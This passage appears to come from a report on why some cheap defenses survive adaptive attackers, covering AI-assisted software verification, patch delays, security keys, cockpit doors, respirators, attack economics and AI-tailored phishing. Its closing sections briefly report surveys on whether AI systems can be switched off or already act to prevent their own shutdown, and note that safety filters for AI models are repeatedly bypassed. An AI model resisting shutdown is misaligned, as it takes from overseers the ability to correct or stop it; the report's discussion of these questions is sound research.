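The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. These tests can find bugs but can't show that none remain, because nobody can try every input. Claude turned the tests into precise mathematical statements and proved that no input smaller than 64 megabytes would cause a crash. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО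 при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specific ways of calling the libraries and assume a simplified Linux system running on RISC-V, a type of chip that most office computers don't use. They rule out crashes and memory errors, but a program without either can still make other mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person.

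The software that verified code depends on can also contain flaws. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. The tests found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the system used to write and check the proof. The program depended on that runtime, but the proof didn't cover it. An attacker who can't get through the verified code can look for a flaw in the software beneath it, which is displacement again, though with fewer places left to try.

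The institute's break-in is consistent with these proofs, because a company's network is made of many programs and its safety also depends on passwords, permissions and settings. Even perfect proofs for all 123 libraries wouldn't have fixed the institute's router. Proofs could still remove whole classes of flaw from the most widely used code. A defender only has to prove a given version of a library once for everyone who uses it, which is much more favorable to the defender than having to shoot down drones one by one.

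Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that security might eventually stop depending on a race to patch. It has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. The proofs also help only if people use the verified code. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three reasons why verification hasn't spread further: older languages such as COBOL can lack the necessary tools, using the tools is expensive, and people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. AI is rapidly reducing the expense and may help with the tools, but getting an organization to replace software that seems to work is slower.

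### Why slow repairs help the attacker

After someone finds a flaw, the people who maintain the software have to confirm it, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Every organization that uses the software then has to install the patch, often after testing it. The attacker can skip nearly all of this work. The patch can even help attackers, who can compare the new code with the old for hints about the flaw.

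The calculation with 100 flaws was for the case where every repair arrives in time. The table shows the average number of flaws the attacker can use if only some repairs do.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | All repairs in time | 80% in time | 50% in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 50 |

If repairs are prompt, very thorough searching by both sides leaves the attacker with almost no usable flaws. If half the repairs come too late, the attacker keeps gaining usable flaws as both sides search harder, and the later stage that favors the defender never arrives. In general, if r is the share of repairs that arrive in time, the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − rp) usable flaws. When r is 50% or less, that number keeps rising until p = 100%, so easier searching helps the defender only if more than half the repairs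 arrive in time.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a fuller model, in which the defender chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them, and the attacker responds. The attacker gives up once the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair passes a threshold, so a defender who finds flaws ten times as fast but repairs them at a tenth of the speed is no better off. The model also implies that speeding up repair helps most where repair is slowest.

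Maintainers are already under pressure. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone. At that rate, an organization that takes an average of 30 days to install each patch will have about 1,000 publicly known, unrepaired flaws on its machines at any moment. Cutting the delay to three days would reduce that to about 100. Many won't matter on a given machine, because it uses only part of the kernel, but somebody has to work out which ones do.

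The open-source maintainers who receive security reports are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures on the flaws Claude has found in open-source software, with separate counts for suspected flaws, confirmed flaws, reports sent and replies from maintainers. It notes that maintainers are receiving more security reports than before. A company can reduce the burden by checking its findings and supplying a working patch, but a maintainer still has to read the patch.

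Defenders could use AI for more of the repair work, but they have to be more careful with it than attackers do. An attacker loses little if their agent crashes somebody else's server, but a hospital whose own agent installs a bad patch may have to cancel operations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a similar warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

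An AI defense can also lose its value as attackers improve. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares what one more unit of AI does for the attacker with what it does for the defender. When the attacker adds AI, the attacks get stronger and the defender's existing AI becomes less effective. The second effect is zero for a defender who uses no AI and grows as the defender relies on more of it. A company should therefore expect to keep paying for AI defenses, though this isn't a reason to avoid them.

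When Chismon gave his warning, software makers had been releasing patches at record rates and nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks. But by November 24, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's findings. AI let attackers work faster, on more targets and for less money. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they were using were new, and that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would have lacked.

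The NCSC blames part of this exposure on years of buying "tech on the cheap" (*Cyber chief*, 2026). An organization in that position would probably benefit more from installing the patches it already has than from buying a new AI defense.

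## Which cheap defenses have held, and why?

Most of the cheap defenses that have lasted longest against attackers who know about them work without anyone having to recognize an attack. A security key won't log its owner in to a fake website, however convincing the site looks. A locked cockpit door keeps passengers out whatever they are carrying. Each of the four pairs below compares a defense like these with a less durable one aimed at the same threat. The pairs are hand-picked, so they can suggest why some defenses last but can't prove it.

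### Security keys and text codes

Phishing uses fake messages and websites to get people to hand over their passwords. Many services therefore ask for a second proof of identity, often a one-time code sent by text. A security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, does the same job. A basic one cost $20 in 2018.

A code sent by text message stops a thief who has only the password. But the user has to type the code in, so a fake site can ask for it and pass it to the real site before it expires. Thieves can also trick a phone company into moving the victim's number to another phone, as KrebsOnSecurity (2018) explains.

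A security key gives the user nothing to type. The browser identifies the site, and the key creates a digital signature specific to that site. Even if a lookalike page fools the user, the key's response to that page won't work on the real site.

Google's *New research* (2019) reports a year-long study of attempts to break into users' accounts. Codes sent by text message stopped all the automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. No user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing, though these users were probably more careful than most.

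Google told KrebsOnSecurity in July 2018 that it had seen no reported or confirmed account takeovers among its more than 85,000 employees since early 2017, when it began requiring physical security keys. A basic key for each employee would have cost about $1.7 million in total. The statement covers only about 18 months and wouldn't include takeovers that nobody noticed.

In the summer of 2022, similar phishing texts reached employees of two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. The attackers used stolen Twilio logins to reach customer data. Three Cloudflare employees also typed their passwords into the fake page, but the attackers couldn't get in because the company required security keys. One-time codes would probably not have stopped them, since the fake page asked for those too.

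### Calling back and looking for blinks

In June 2018, Yuezun Li, Ming-Ching Chang and Siwei Lyu of the University at Albany described a way to detect fake videos by checking whether the people in them blinked. Face-swapping programs learned from photos found online, which rarely show people with their eyes closed, so the faces they produced seldom blinked. The test worked well on the fakes of the time.

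Within weeks of posting a draft about the blinking test, the team received anonymous emails with links to fake videos in which people blinked more normally. Forgers could correct the flaw in their own software by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data. Even those who had never heard of the test would probably have fixed the blinking, because they wanted realistic faces. A viewer who still relied on the test might then trust a fake because it blinked.

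Someone who receives an unusual request by phone can hang up and call the supposed caller on a number they already have. This works however convincing the fake is, because the forger isn't on the second call.

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the original message but found the video call convincing. Calling the real chief financial officer would very likely have exposed the fraud.

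The evidence for calling back is weaker than the evidence for security keys. It is mostly cases like Arup's, in which a call would have helped, and those cases don't show how often people who are supposed to call back do so.

### Cockpit doors and metal detectors

American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared the detectors with three other policies against terrorism, including tougher laws and a retaliatory strike on Libya, and found that the detectors were the most successful.

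Attackers offset some of that success by switching to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler found that attacks on diplomats fell along with hijackings, while kidnappings, other hostage takings and assassinations increased. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* says that other complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one, although Public Safety Canada notes that almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures exist.

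The detectors also screened for only some of the tools a hijacker might use. On September 11, 2001, hijackers took over four airliners with short knives and other simple weapons, and the rules at the time allowed small blades on board.

After those attacks, the United States required airlines to fit reinforced, locked cockpit doors by April 2003. The door keeps a hijacker away from the controls even if screeners miss his weapon. Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated in 2008 that the doors cost about $40 million a year, compared with roughly $900 million for air marshals. No hijacker has since broken through one and taken control of an American airliner. The doors are only part of the reason, because passengers and crew who remember 2001 are also much more likely to fight back.

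After the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit on March 24, 2015, the co-pilot locked him out and deliberately flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The crew could use an emergency code to open the door if the pilots became unconscious, but someone in the cockpit could override it. Without the override, a hijacker could have forced a flight attendant to enter the code.

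The cockpit door worked as designed, but the attacker was inside the cockpit. European regulators soon recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times, then relaxed the advice the following year. A second person helps against a suicidal pilot, but someone has to open the door each time a flight attendant goes in to fill in for a pilot who steps out.

Enders and Sandler measured displacement from metal detectors, but nobody seems to have done the same for cockpit doors, and some would-be hijackers may have turned to bombs. We therefore can't conclude that only the detectors cause displacement. The better argument for the doors is that they make it much harder to use an airliner as a missile, which was the most destructive option.

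### Respirators and antibody drugs

A virus can adapt without having intentions. If a mutation helps it survive a drug, the mutated version will spread more easily among people who take that drug. That version may also spread for unrelated reasons, and the drug will stop working in that case too.

Antibody drugs for COVID-19 attached to particular spots on the spike protein that the virus uses to enter cells. In a large trial, a combination of two of them, casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced hospitalizations and deaths among high-risk patients by about 70%. But new variants changed the spots where the drugs attached, and American regulators withdrew or suspended one drug after another.

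| Antibody drug | First authorized in the US | Authorization ended or suspended nationwide | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamlanivimab, used alone | November 2020 | April 2021 | 5 months |
| Casirivimab and imdevimab | November 2020 | January 2022 | 14 months |
| Sotrovimab | May 2021 | April 2022 | 10 months |
| Evusheld | December 2021 | January 2023 | 13 months |
| Bebtelovimab | February 2022 | November 2022 | 9 months |

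These drugs were still worth having. The US government paid about $2,100 a dose for the casirivimab combination in 2021, and a treatment that keeps a high-risk patient out of the hospital can easily save more than that. But a government couldn't buy a large stock and expect it to work two years later.

An N95 respirator is a close-fitting mask that must filter out at least 95% of test particles of about the size hardest to catch. Its fibers trap particles by physical contact and electric charge, so the filter works the same way whatever virus the particles carry. A more contagious variant can make a given amount of leakage more dangerous without making the filter obsolete.

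A government preparing for an unknown disease, whether natural or engineered, can stockpile respirators without knowing which pathogen will arrive, whereas an antibody drug has to match the pathogen. The respirators still have to be available in time. In early 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks in a year.

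### Why many weak defenses survive

Many people use defenses much weaker than a code sent by text message and come to no harm. Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* About two billion people then used the internet, and most ignored most security advice, yet estimates suggested that fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a given year.

People often say that security is only as strong as its weakest link. That is a reasonable description of one determined attacker pursuing one person. But an attacker who wants money from a large population can't afford to look for everybody's weakest link. The attacker picks a method, tries it on a great many people, and needs the total gain to exceed the total cost. In slightly simplified notation, the attack pays only if

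(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) > C(n)

Here p is the chance that a given person falls for the attack, G is what the attacker would gain from that person, s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft, and C(n) is the cost of attacking n people.

Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as their bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one person in a million. If each of those people has $100 in the account, the attacker gains an average of a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they will all break into the same few accounts and have to split the money.

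People with better passwords therefore partly protect people with bad ones. People with bad passwords can also protect one another if their passwords differ, because no single guess then works on many of them.

Even a successful break-in may not pay. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that stealing bank passwords is often easier than getting the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. Thieves can use each mule only once or twice before the bank notices.

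Finding people worth attacking is also hard. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker needs a visible sign about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites a study in which a positive mammogram was only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

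Florêncio and Herley noted that thieves had little reason to attack accounts with one-time codes while equally valuable accounts had only passwords. Some of the codes' early success therefore came from other accounts being easier to attack, and that protection would shrink as more accounts used codes.

Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that the model doesn't cover revenge, jealousy, spies or anyone else pursuing a particular person. In its 2019 study, Google described criminals who offered to break into a chosen account for about $750 and kept trying for more than a month. Google estimated that only one user in a million faced that level of risk, but those users aren't protected by the fact that the average account isn't worth attacking.

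### What cheap AI labor changes

AI weakens this protection because it can do work for each victim that used to require a person. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers used to choose between attacking many people crudely and a few people carefully, and that language models could let them attack many people carefully.

The best measurement so far comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails that AI had tailored to each recipient, and 24.2% for 100 emails that people had tailored. The AI-tailored emails cost about $0.03 each, while people took nearly 12 hours to write their 100.

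In an earlier experiment, AI seemed to do as well as experts, but the experts didn't tailor their emails to each person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reported click rates of 54% for both, compared with 12% for ordinary spam, in a test with 101 people. According to a preprint of the same study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the experts sent one email to everyone in their group. In the larger study, people tailored each message and did much better than the AI.

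But the attacker needs the most profitable email, which isn't necessarily the best one. The table shows the profit for two assumed values of a click, using the click rates from the larger study. The calculation assumes that a human writer costs $20 an hour and that generic emails cost almost nothing.

| 1,000 emails | Clicks | Cost | Profit if a click is worth $1 | Profit if a click is worth $0.20 |
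|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 39 | about $0 | $39 | $8 |
| Tailored by AI | 100 | $30 | $70 | −$10 |
| Tailored by a person | 242 | $2,400 | −$2,158 | −$2,352 |

On these numbers, tailoring emails by hand is more profitable than sending generic ones only if a click is worth more than about $12 to the attacker. AI lowers that threshold to about $0.50, so attackers would now have reason to tailor emails to many people they previously wouldn't have singled out.

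Cheap labor doesn't make every neglected attack profitable. At $0.03 per person, looking for dogs' names would still cost 300 times as much as it brought in. AI can write to a victim more easily than it can recruit a money mule or stop a bank from reversing a transfer. Banks can also use AI for defenses that once took too much work, such as the fake accounts Herley suggested creating to waste attackers' effort.

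A defense that works only because an attack costs slightly too much may not last long, because attacks can get cheaper. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues used a model to look for flaws in 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It found three serious ones for $270, or $90 each, which they judged too expensive for attackers. But they also found that a newer model could pick out passwords in emails more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

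AI should also affect text codes and security keys differently. In Google's study, text codes let through 4% of bulk phishing and 24% of targeted attacks. At that rate, 40 of 1,000 bulk phishing attacks would succeed. If AI made half of them as effective as the targeted attacks of 2019, 140 would succeed, even though the codes themselves hadn't changed. Better-written emails don't help against a security key, because the key doesn't process their text. Spam filters do, and the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 test emails.

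### Five conditions and the cases that strain them

The comparisons support five conditions for a cheap defense to last:

- It relies on something the attacker can't change.
- It blocks every route the attacker can afford.
- The defender can update it.
- It works without perfect behavior.
- An attack costs more than it yields.

Few defenses meet all five, and some last without doing so.

Whether a defense relies on **something the attacker can't change** best separates those that lasted from those that didn't. Forgers could change how their fakes blinked, but not who answers the chief financial officer's phone. Fibers trap particles the same way even when the virus changes its spike protein. Withholding an AI agent's permission to send messages also relies on something an attacker can't change, as do mathematical proofs about software.

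Calling back doesn't always meet the condition, because a thief who takes over a phone number can change who answers. The defense therefore depends on the phone company's checks. For a large payment, a company could require calls to two people, or a call to an office line that is harder to hijack than a mobile number.

Requiring a defense to block every route an attacker can afford is too strict if taken literally, since even security keys don't do that. People lose their keys, so a company needs another way to let them back in, and an attacker can pretend to be an employee who has lost one. In September 2023, attackers reportedly used a call to the help desk to get into the systems of MGM Resorts, a casino company. MGM put the cost at about $100 million. Requests for help getting back in are hard to treat as suspicious because they are so common. In one Google experiment, 38% of users didn't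 have their phone with them when asked to use it to prove their identity.

A reader commenting on KrebsOnSecurity's article complained that security keys only push attackers toward other methods. Brian Krebs, who runs the site, agreed that keys don't stop every kind of attack and asked, "Does that make it not worth doing?" Keys are still worth using, provided the remaining attacks are harder or do less damage. British banks had a worse experience with chip cards. *The Iterated Weakest Link* describes how fraudsters kept cloning British cards but withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that didn't check the chip. The banks had expected fraud to fall at home, but they hadn't expected criminals to switch to foreign machines so quickly.

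A defense needs updates mainly when it doesn't meet the first condition. Respirators have gone through several waves of new variants without a redesign. Drug companies updated their antibodies, but the virus changed faster than they could replace them. Nobody can update a mask in an old photo.

Security keys are a more awkward case. In 2024, researchers found a flaw in a chip used in many popular keys, and owners couldn't install a fix. Most could reasonably keep using their keys, because an attacker would need to get hold of the key itself and use specialized equipment costing roughly $10,000. If the attack had worked over the internet, companies would have had to replace millions of keys by hand, so a defense that can't be updated needs a large margin of safety.

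Cloudflare's employees made the mistake that phishing training is supposed to prevent, and it didn't matter. Respirators depend much more on consistent use. Someone who wears a perfectly fitted N95 for 80% of their exposure to a virus still breathes in about 24% of the particles they would have without it. Raising the filter's efficiency from 95% to 99% reduces that only to about 21%, while wearing the original N95 all the time would cut it to 5%.

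A 2022 trial by Mark Loeb and colleagues shows how hard it can be to reduce infections, even with a good filter. Among about 1,000 health workers caring for patients, 9.3% of those told to wear N95s caught COVID-19, compared with 10.5% of those told to wear ordinary medical masks. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from N95s. Some workers probably caught the virus outside work, where the trial did not assign masks. The result is weak evidence about the filter itself, but it is a reason not to use laboratory figures to predict what a mask policy will achieve.

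Calling back also depends on employees choosing to do it, and an employee who believes a video call sees no reason to check it. A company can rely less on that employee's judgment by having its payment software hold any transfer to a new account until a second employee has logged a call. Staff can still lie about making the call, but a fake that convinces only one person is no longer enough to get the money out.

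**Cost and yield.** A technically weak defense can last for years if breaking it costs more than it yields, but only against attackers who care about profit. This protects the owner of a $100 bank account who uses a dog's name as a password, but not against a pilot who intends to die. The same defense can also stop working if, for example, the account becomes more valuable or AI makes the attack cheaper. A company that still relies on text codes should therefore check from time to time what a break-in would be worth and what it would cost.

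## Why do simple fixes sound convincing, and how can one be tested?

A simple fix sounds convincing partly because it often does work against the current threat. To see its flaw, a person has to think about what the attacker will do next. Nobody seems to have tested directly why people accept a simple fix as a reason to dismiss a threat. The best-supported explanation comes from experiments with games, in which most people think only a step or two ahead.

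### One or two steps ahead

In the number-guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins a prize. Even if everyone else picked 100, a player shouldn't guess above 67. If all the players realize this, nobody should guess above 45. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit until the only consistent choice is 0.

Real groups stop well short of that. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) report in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that the average guess is typically between 20 and 35. In their model, players who take no steps of reasoning pick at random, so their guesses average 50. One-step players assume everyone else guesses at random, and pick 33. Two-step players expect a mix of zero-step and one-step players, and pick about 26. Across 24 sets of results, the median estimate was 1.61 steps per player. At that value,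 the model implies that 58% of players take one or two steps and 20% take none.

Someone who says that a mask defeats facial recognition is reasoning like a one-step player. A mask works well against software that stays the same. The next step is to ask what the software's developer will do once many people wear masks. The model also assumes that every player believes they have thought further than everyone else, which would explain why people feel no need to take that step.

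This is only an analogy, since the players were guessing numbers, not judging threats. In some other games, people come close to the theoretical prediction on their first try, but Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, conclude that first responses often depart from the theory in systematic ways. When the same group plays the guessing game repeatedly, its average moves close to 0. The explanation should therefore fit a newcomer to a debate about AI better than a bank's fraud team, which has dealt with real criminals many times.

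A player can also lose the game by thinking too far ahead. If the average is 30, the target is 20, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 loses to one who guessed 22. A defender who assumes that every attacker will anticipate everything makes a similar mistake.

### Designers who can't break their own designs

Anyone can invent a cipher that they can't break themselves. In *Schneier's Law*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier says it is a mistake to treat this as evidence that nobody else can break it. He notes that Charles Babbage complained of the same overconfidence in 1864. A reader of the post added a story from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann devised a cipher that he thought even governments couldn't crack. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, one of which assigned cracking it as homework.

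In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no training in cryptography who wanted to design his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the company broke the new version in two days.

Schneier explains in *The Security Mindset* that engineers think about how to make things work, while attackers think about how to make them fail. He describes a student who collected her car from a dealership by telling the attendant only her last name. Most customers would be pleased with the quick service, but a person who thinks like an attacker wonders who else could collect the car that way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later quoted this essay in *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*.

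These anecdotes come from people who break systems for a living and may remember their successes best. The repeated failure of published defenses for AI models is stronger evidence, because some of the designers had tried to attack their own work and still missed attacks that outsiders found. Even that record doesn't show why. The designers may have lacked imagination, but they may also have lacked time or been reluctant to ruin a promising result.

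### Fixing the plot of the film

A vivid story gives people particular details to fix. After Richard Reid tried to hide a bomb in his shoes on a flight, passengers had to take off their shoes. After bombers attacked the London Underground, American officials began searching subway passengers. Schneier (2005) argues in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots* that such measures work only if officials guess the next plot correctly, and that guarding the subways may lead terrorists to bomb a bus. He would rather spend the money on investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the target is.

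The chicken wire in the dispute over *Slaughterbots* was a fix of this kind. It was a defense against the palm-sized drones in the film, but the film's makers were worried about cheap autonomous weapons in general.

Schneier also blames incentives. An official who turns off cell phone service in one tunnel has done their job even if terrorists bomb a different tunnel. Politicians also like measures that voters can see. So an organization may adopt a narrow fix even if nobody there expects it to help much.

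He overstates the case in saying that defending subways leaves people "no safer overall", since attackers often don't shift completely from one target to another. Locked cockpit doors were a response to a specific plot, and they have held for more than 20 years. A fix inspired by one scenario can be good if it also blocks the variations an attacker would try next.

### What surveys show about the off switch

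There is little direct evidence on how many people believe they could simply switch off a dangerous AI. In the most relevant survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". About 35% agreed. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

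Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried are also more likely to learn the vocabulary. The sample is also small. About one in ten of those invited took part, and only 23% of the experts who did knew the term well or fairly well, so the 15% probably represents three or four people. Reading a short passage about AI had little clear effect on participants' views, which is reason to doubt that a little more information would change many minds. The strong wording of "always just" might also lead an expert to disagree even if they think the switch would nearly always work.

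Pollsters ask the public different questions. In June 2026, 86% of 1,007 likely US voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Some may have thought such a switch would solve the problem, and others may have feared that no reliable one exists.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that fewer than half said AI can already act to prevent its own shutdown. The survey counted that answer as correct, although researchers disagree about what the shutdown experiments show. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of Americans said in August 2026 that they understood the basics of how AI works. It also reports a gap between what people knew and what they thought they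 knew.

None of these surveys measured whether hearing about a simple fix makes people less worried. Researchers could test that by giving two groups the same warning, telling only one group about a simple fix, and asking both how serious the threat is.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

Professional analysts can also treat an attacker as if the attacker never responded. Barry Ezell and his colleagues wrote that judging the probability of a terrorist attack was not fundamentally different from judging that of a natural disaster or an engineering failure. Brown and Cox replied with counterexamples, one of which uses an invented record of past attacks.

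| Who attacked | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

An analyst who has only the combined figures would defend against A, which has succeeded about four times as often as B. But both groups of attackers succeed more often with B. A looks more dangerous in the combined figures because elite attackers have mostly used it. If a new defense made A hopeless and everyone switched to B with the same success rates, successful attacks would rise from 615 to about 1,029. The elite attackers might have had a reason to avoid B, such as its cost, in which case fewer would switch. The analyst can't tell from the combined figures whether they did.

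Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. Both points are right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the usual formula misleads people in practice, or that the alternative works for a whole country's ports and power stations.

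They suggest instead choosing a defense that does reasonably well whatever the attacker knows. Their example of two ports, one easier to attack than the other, shows the advantage. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from their numbers.

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Protect only the easier port | Protect both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
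| Whether the attack on the easier port would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker chooses the harder port when both attacks would work. If the attacker learns nothing, protecting both ports is worse than betting on the easier one, but only the bet can be disastrously worse than the alternative.

Brown and Cox also quote an evaluation of a US military program for forecasting political crises. Simple models that relied heavily on what happened in the previous period came close to the program's target of 80% accuracy, yet they missed every new outbreak of conflict. A simple defense's record can mislead in the same way if it comes entirely from before attackers responded.

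### Warnings that nothing can refute

People can also be too quick to reject a simple defense. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that an observation can show that something is insecure but not that it is secure. For example, the claim that somebody will guess a six-character password has no deadline, so it can't be refuted by the time that passes without a correct guess. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for 15 years without trouble, and even that doesn't refute the claim.

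Security advice tends to accumulate because a new attack is a reason to add a rule, but no evidence can show that an old rule was unnecessary. Herley calculates that following the advice to memorize a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would be equivalent to memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi. Most users ignore long, unranked lists of advice.

The claim that a sufficiently capable attacker will get around a fix has the same defect. If a filter holds for a year, a critic can say that the right attacker hasn't tried yet. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticizes arguments that people could not shut down a misbehaving AI on related grounds. It finds that both the informal and the mathematical versions need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe. This finding doesn't show that shutdown would work.

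A claim that nobody can refute may still be true, and Herley doesn't say the password rules are worthless. A measure can also be valuable even if it seems to make no difference. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of people for several years to see whether a defense against it helps.

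Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, a critic of a filter could predict that a team with knowledge of the design, a month and $10,000 will get past the filter in at least half of its attempts. If the team falls short, the critic was wrong about that team and budget. Herley adds that changing methods usually takes resources, so probability estimates can be very useful when analysts account for this. This is a reasonable limit on Brown and Cox's criticism.

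Rejecting a partial defense can be expensive. A company that loses $10 million a year to fraud might be able to buy a $200,000-a-year measure that would still prevent a fifth of the losses after criminals adapted to it. A manager who rejects the measure because 80% of the losses would continue costs the company a net $1.8 million a year.

### A procedure for testing a cheap defense

The following steps guard against both mistakes:

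1. State the threat, including who the attacker is and how long the defense has to work.
2. List the routes the attacker could take, including those the defense doesn't touch.
3. Find out who moves last.
4. Price each side's next move.
5. Test the defense with an attacker who knows about it.
6. Estimate how long it will last, and set a date to check.

A bank might receive calls from criminals who use AI to imitate customers' voices. It could train its staff to spot flaws in the fake voices, or have them hang up and call the customer on the number in its records. The figures in this example are illustrative.

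The bank expects 100 fake calls a month for two years, each trying to steal $5,000. The criminals could respond to the check by using better voice software, taking over a customer's phone number, talking an employee into skipping the check, or moving on to another bank.

The criminals can respond to either defense after the bank has chosen it. If staff learn to spot flaws, the criminals can switch to software that makes fewer of them, but a better imitation doesn't help them if staff call back.

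One way to test a fix is to compare what each side would have to spend on its next move. Better voice software costs the criminals almost nothing, since developers are already improving it for legitimate customers, but the bank has to retrain its staff each time. Defeating a callback is harder because the criminals must take over each victim's phone number. If an attempt costs $1,000 and succeeds half the time, they spend an average of $2,000 for each number they take over. That is still less than the $5,000 they hope to steal, so the bank shouldn't assume that calling back will work forever. It might next hold large transfers to new accounts for a day, which gives the real customer time to object.

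To test both defenses, the bank hires testers, tells them how each defense works, and has them call employees who don't know which calls are tests. Playing recordings of last year's fakes would be a static test and would make spotting flaws look more effective than it is. The bank also needs to make enough calls, because even if 20 test calls all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

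Based on the test and the recent progress of voice software, the bank estimates that spotting flaws will stop 80% of fake calls for the first six months and 10% for the next 18 months. Calling back stops 95% of fake calls when staff do it, but they do it only 70% of the time, so it stops 66.5% throughout the two years.

| Defense | Stopped in first 6 months (600 calls) | Stopped in next 18 months (1,800 calls) | Stopped over two years (2,400 calls) |
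|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flaws | 480 (80%) | 180 (10%) | 660 (27.5%) |
| Calling back | 399 (66.5%) | 1,197 (66.5%) | 1,596 (66.5%) |

Calling back is the better defense for a bank that needs two years of protection, even though spotting flaws looks better on the first day. Calling back overtakes spotting flaws during the eighth month and ends up stopping 936 more thefts, worth about $4.7 million. Spotting flaws would be the better choice if the bank planned to stop accepting transfer requests by phone after six months.

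The bank can also check how much its choice depends on the estimates. If criminals began taking over phone numbers after six months, calling back would still be the better choice as long as it stopped at least 14.5% of the later calls. The bank could test its prediction by introducing calling back at half of its branches and stating in advance how much less those branches should lose than the others.

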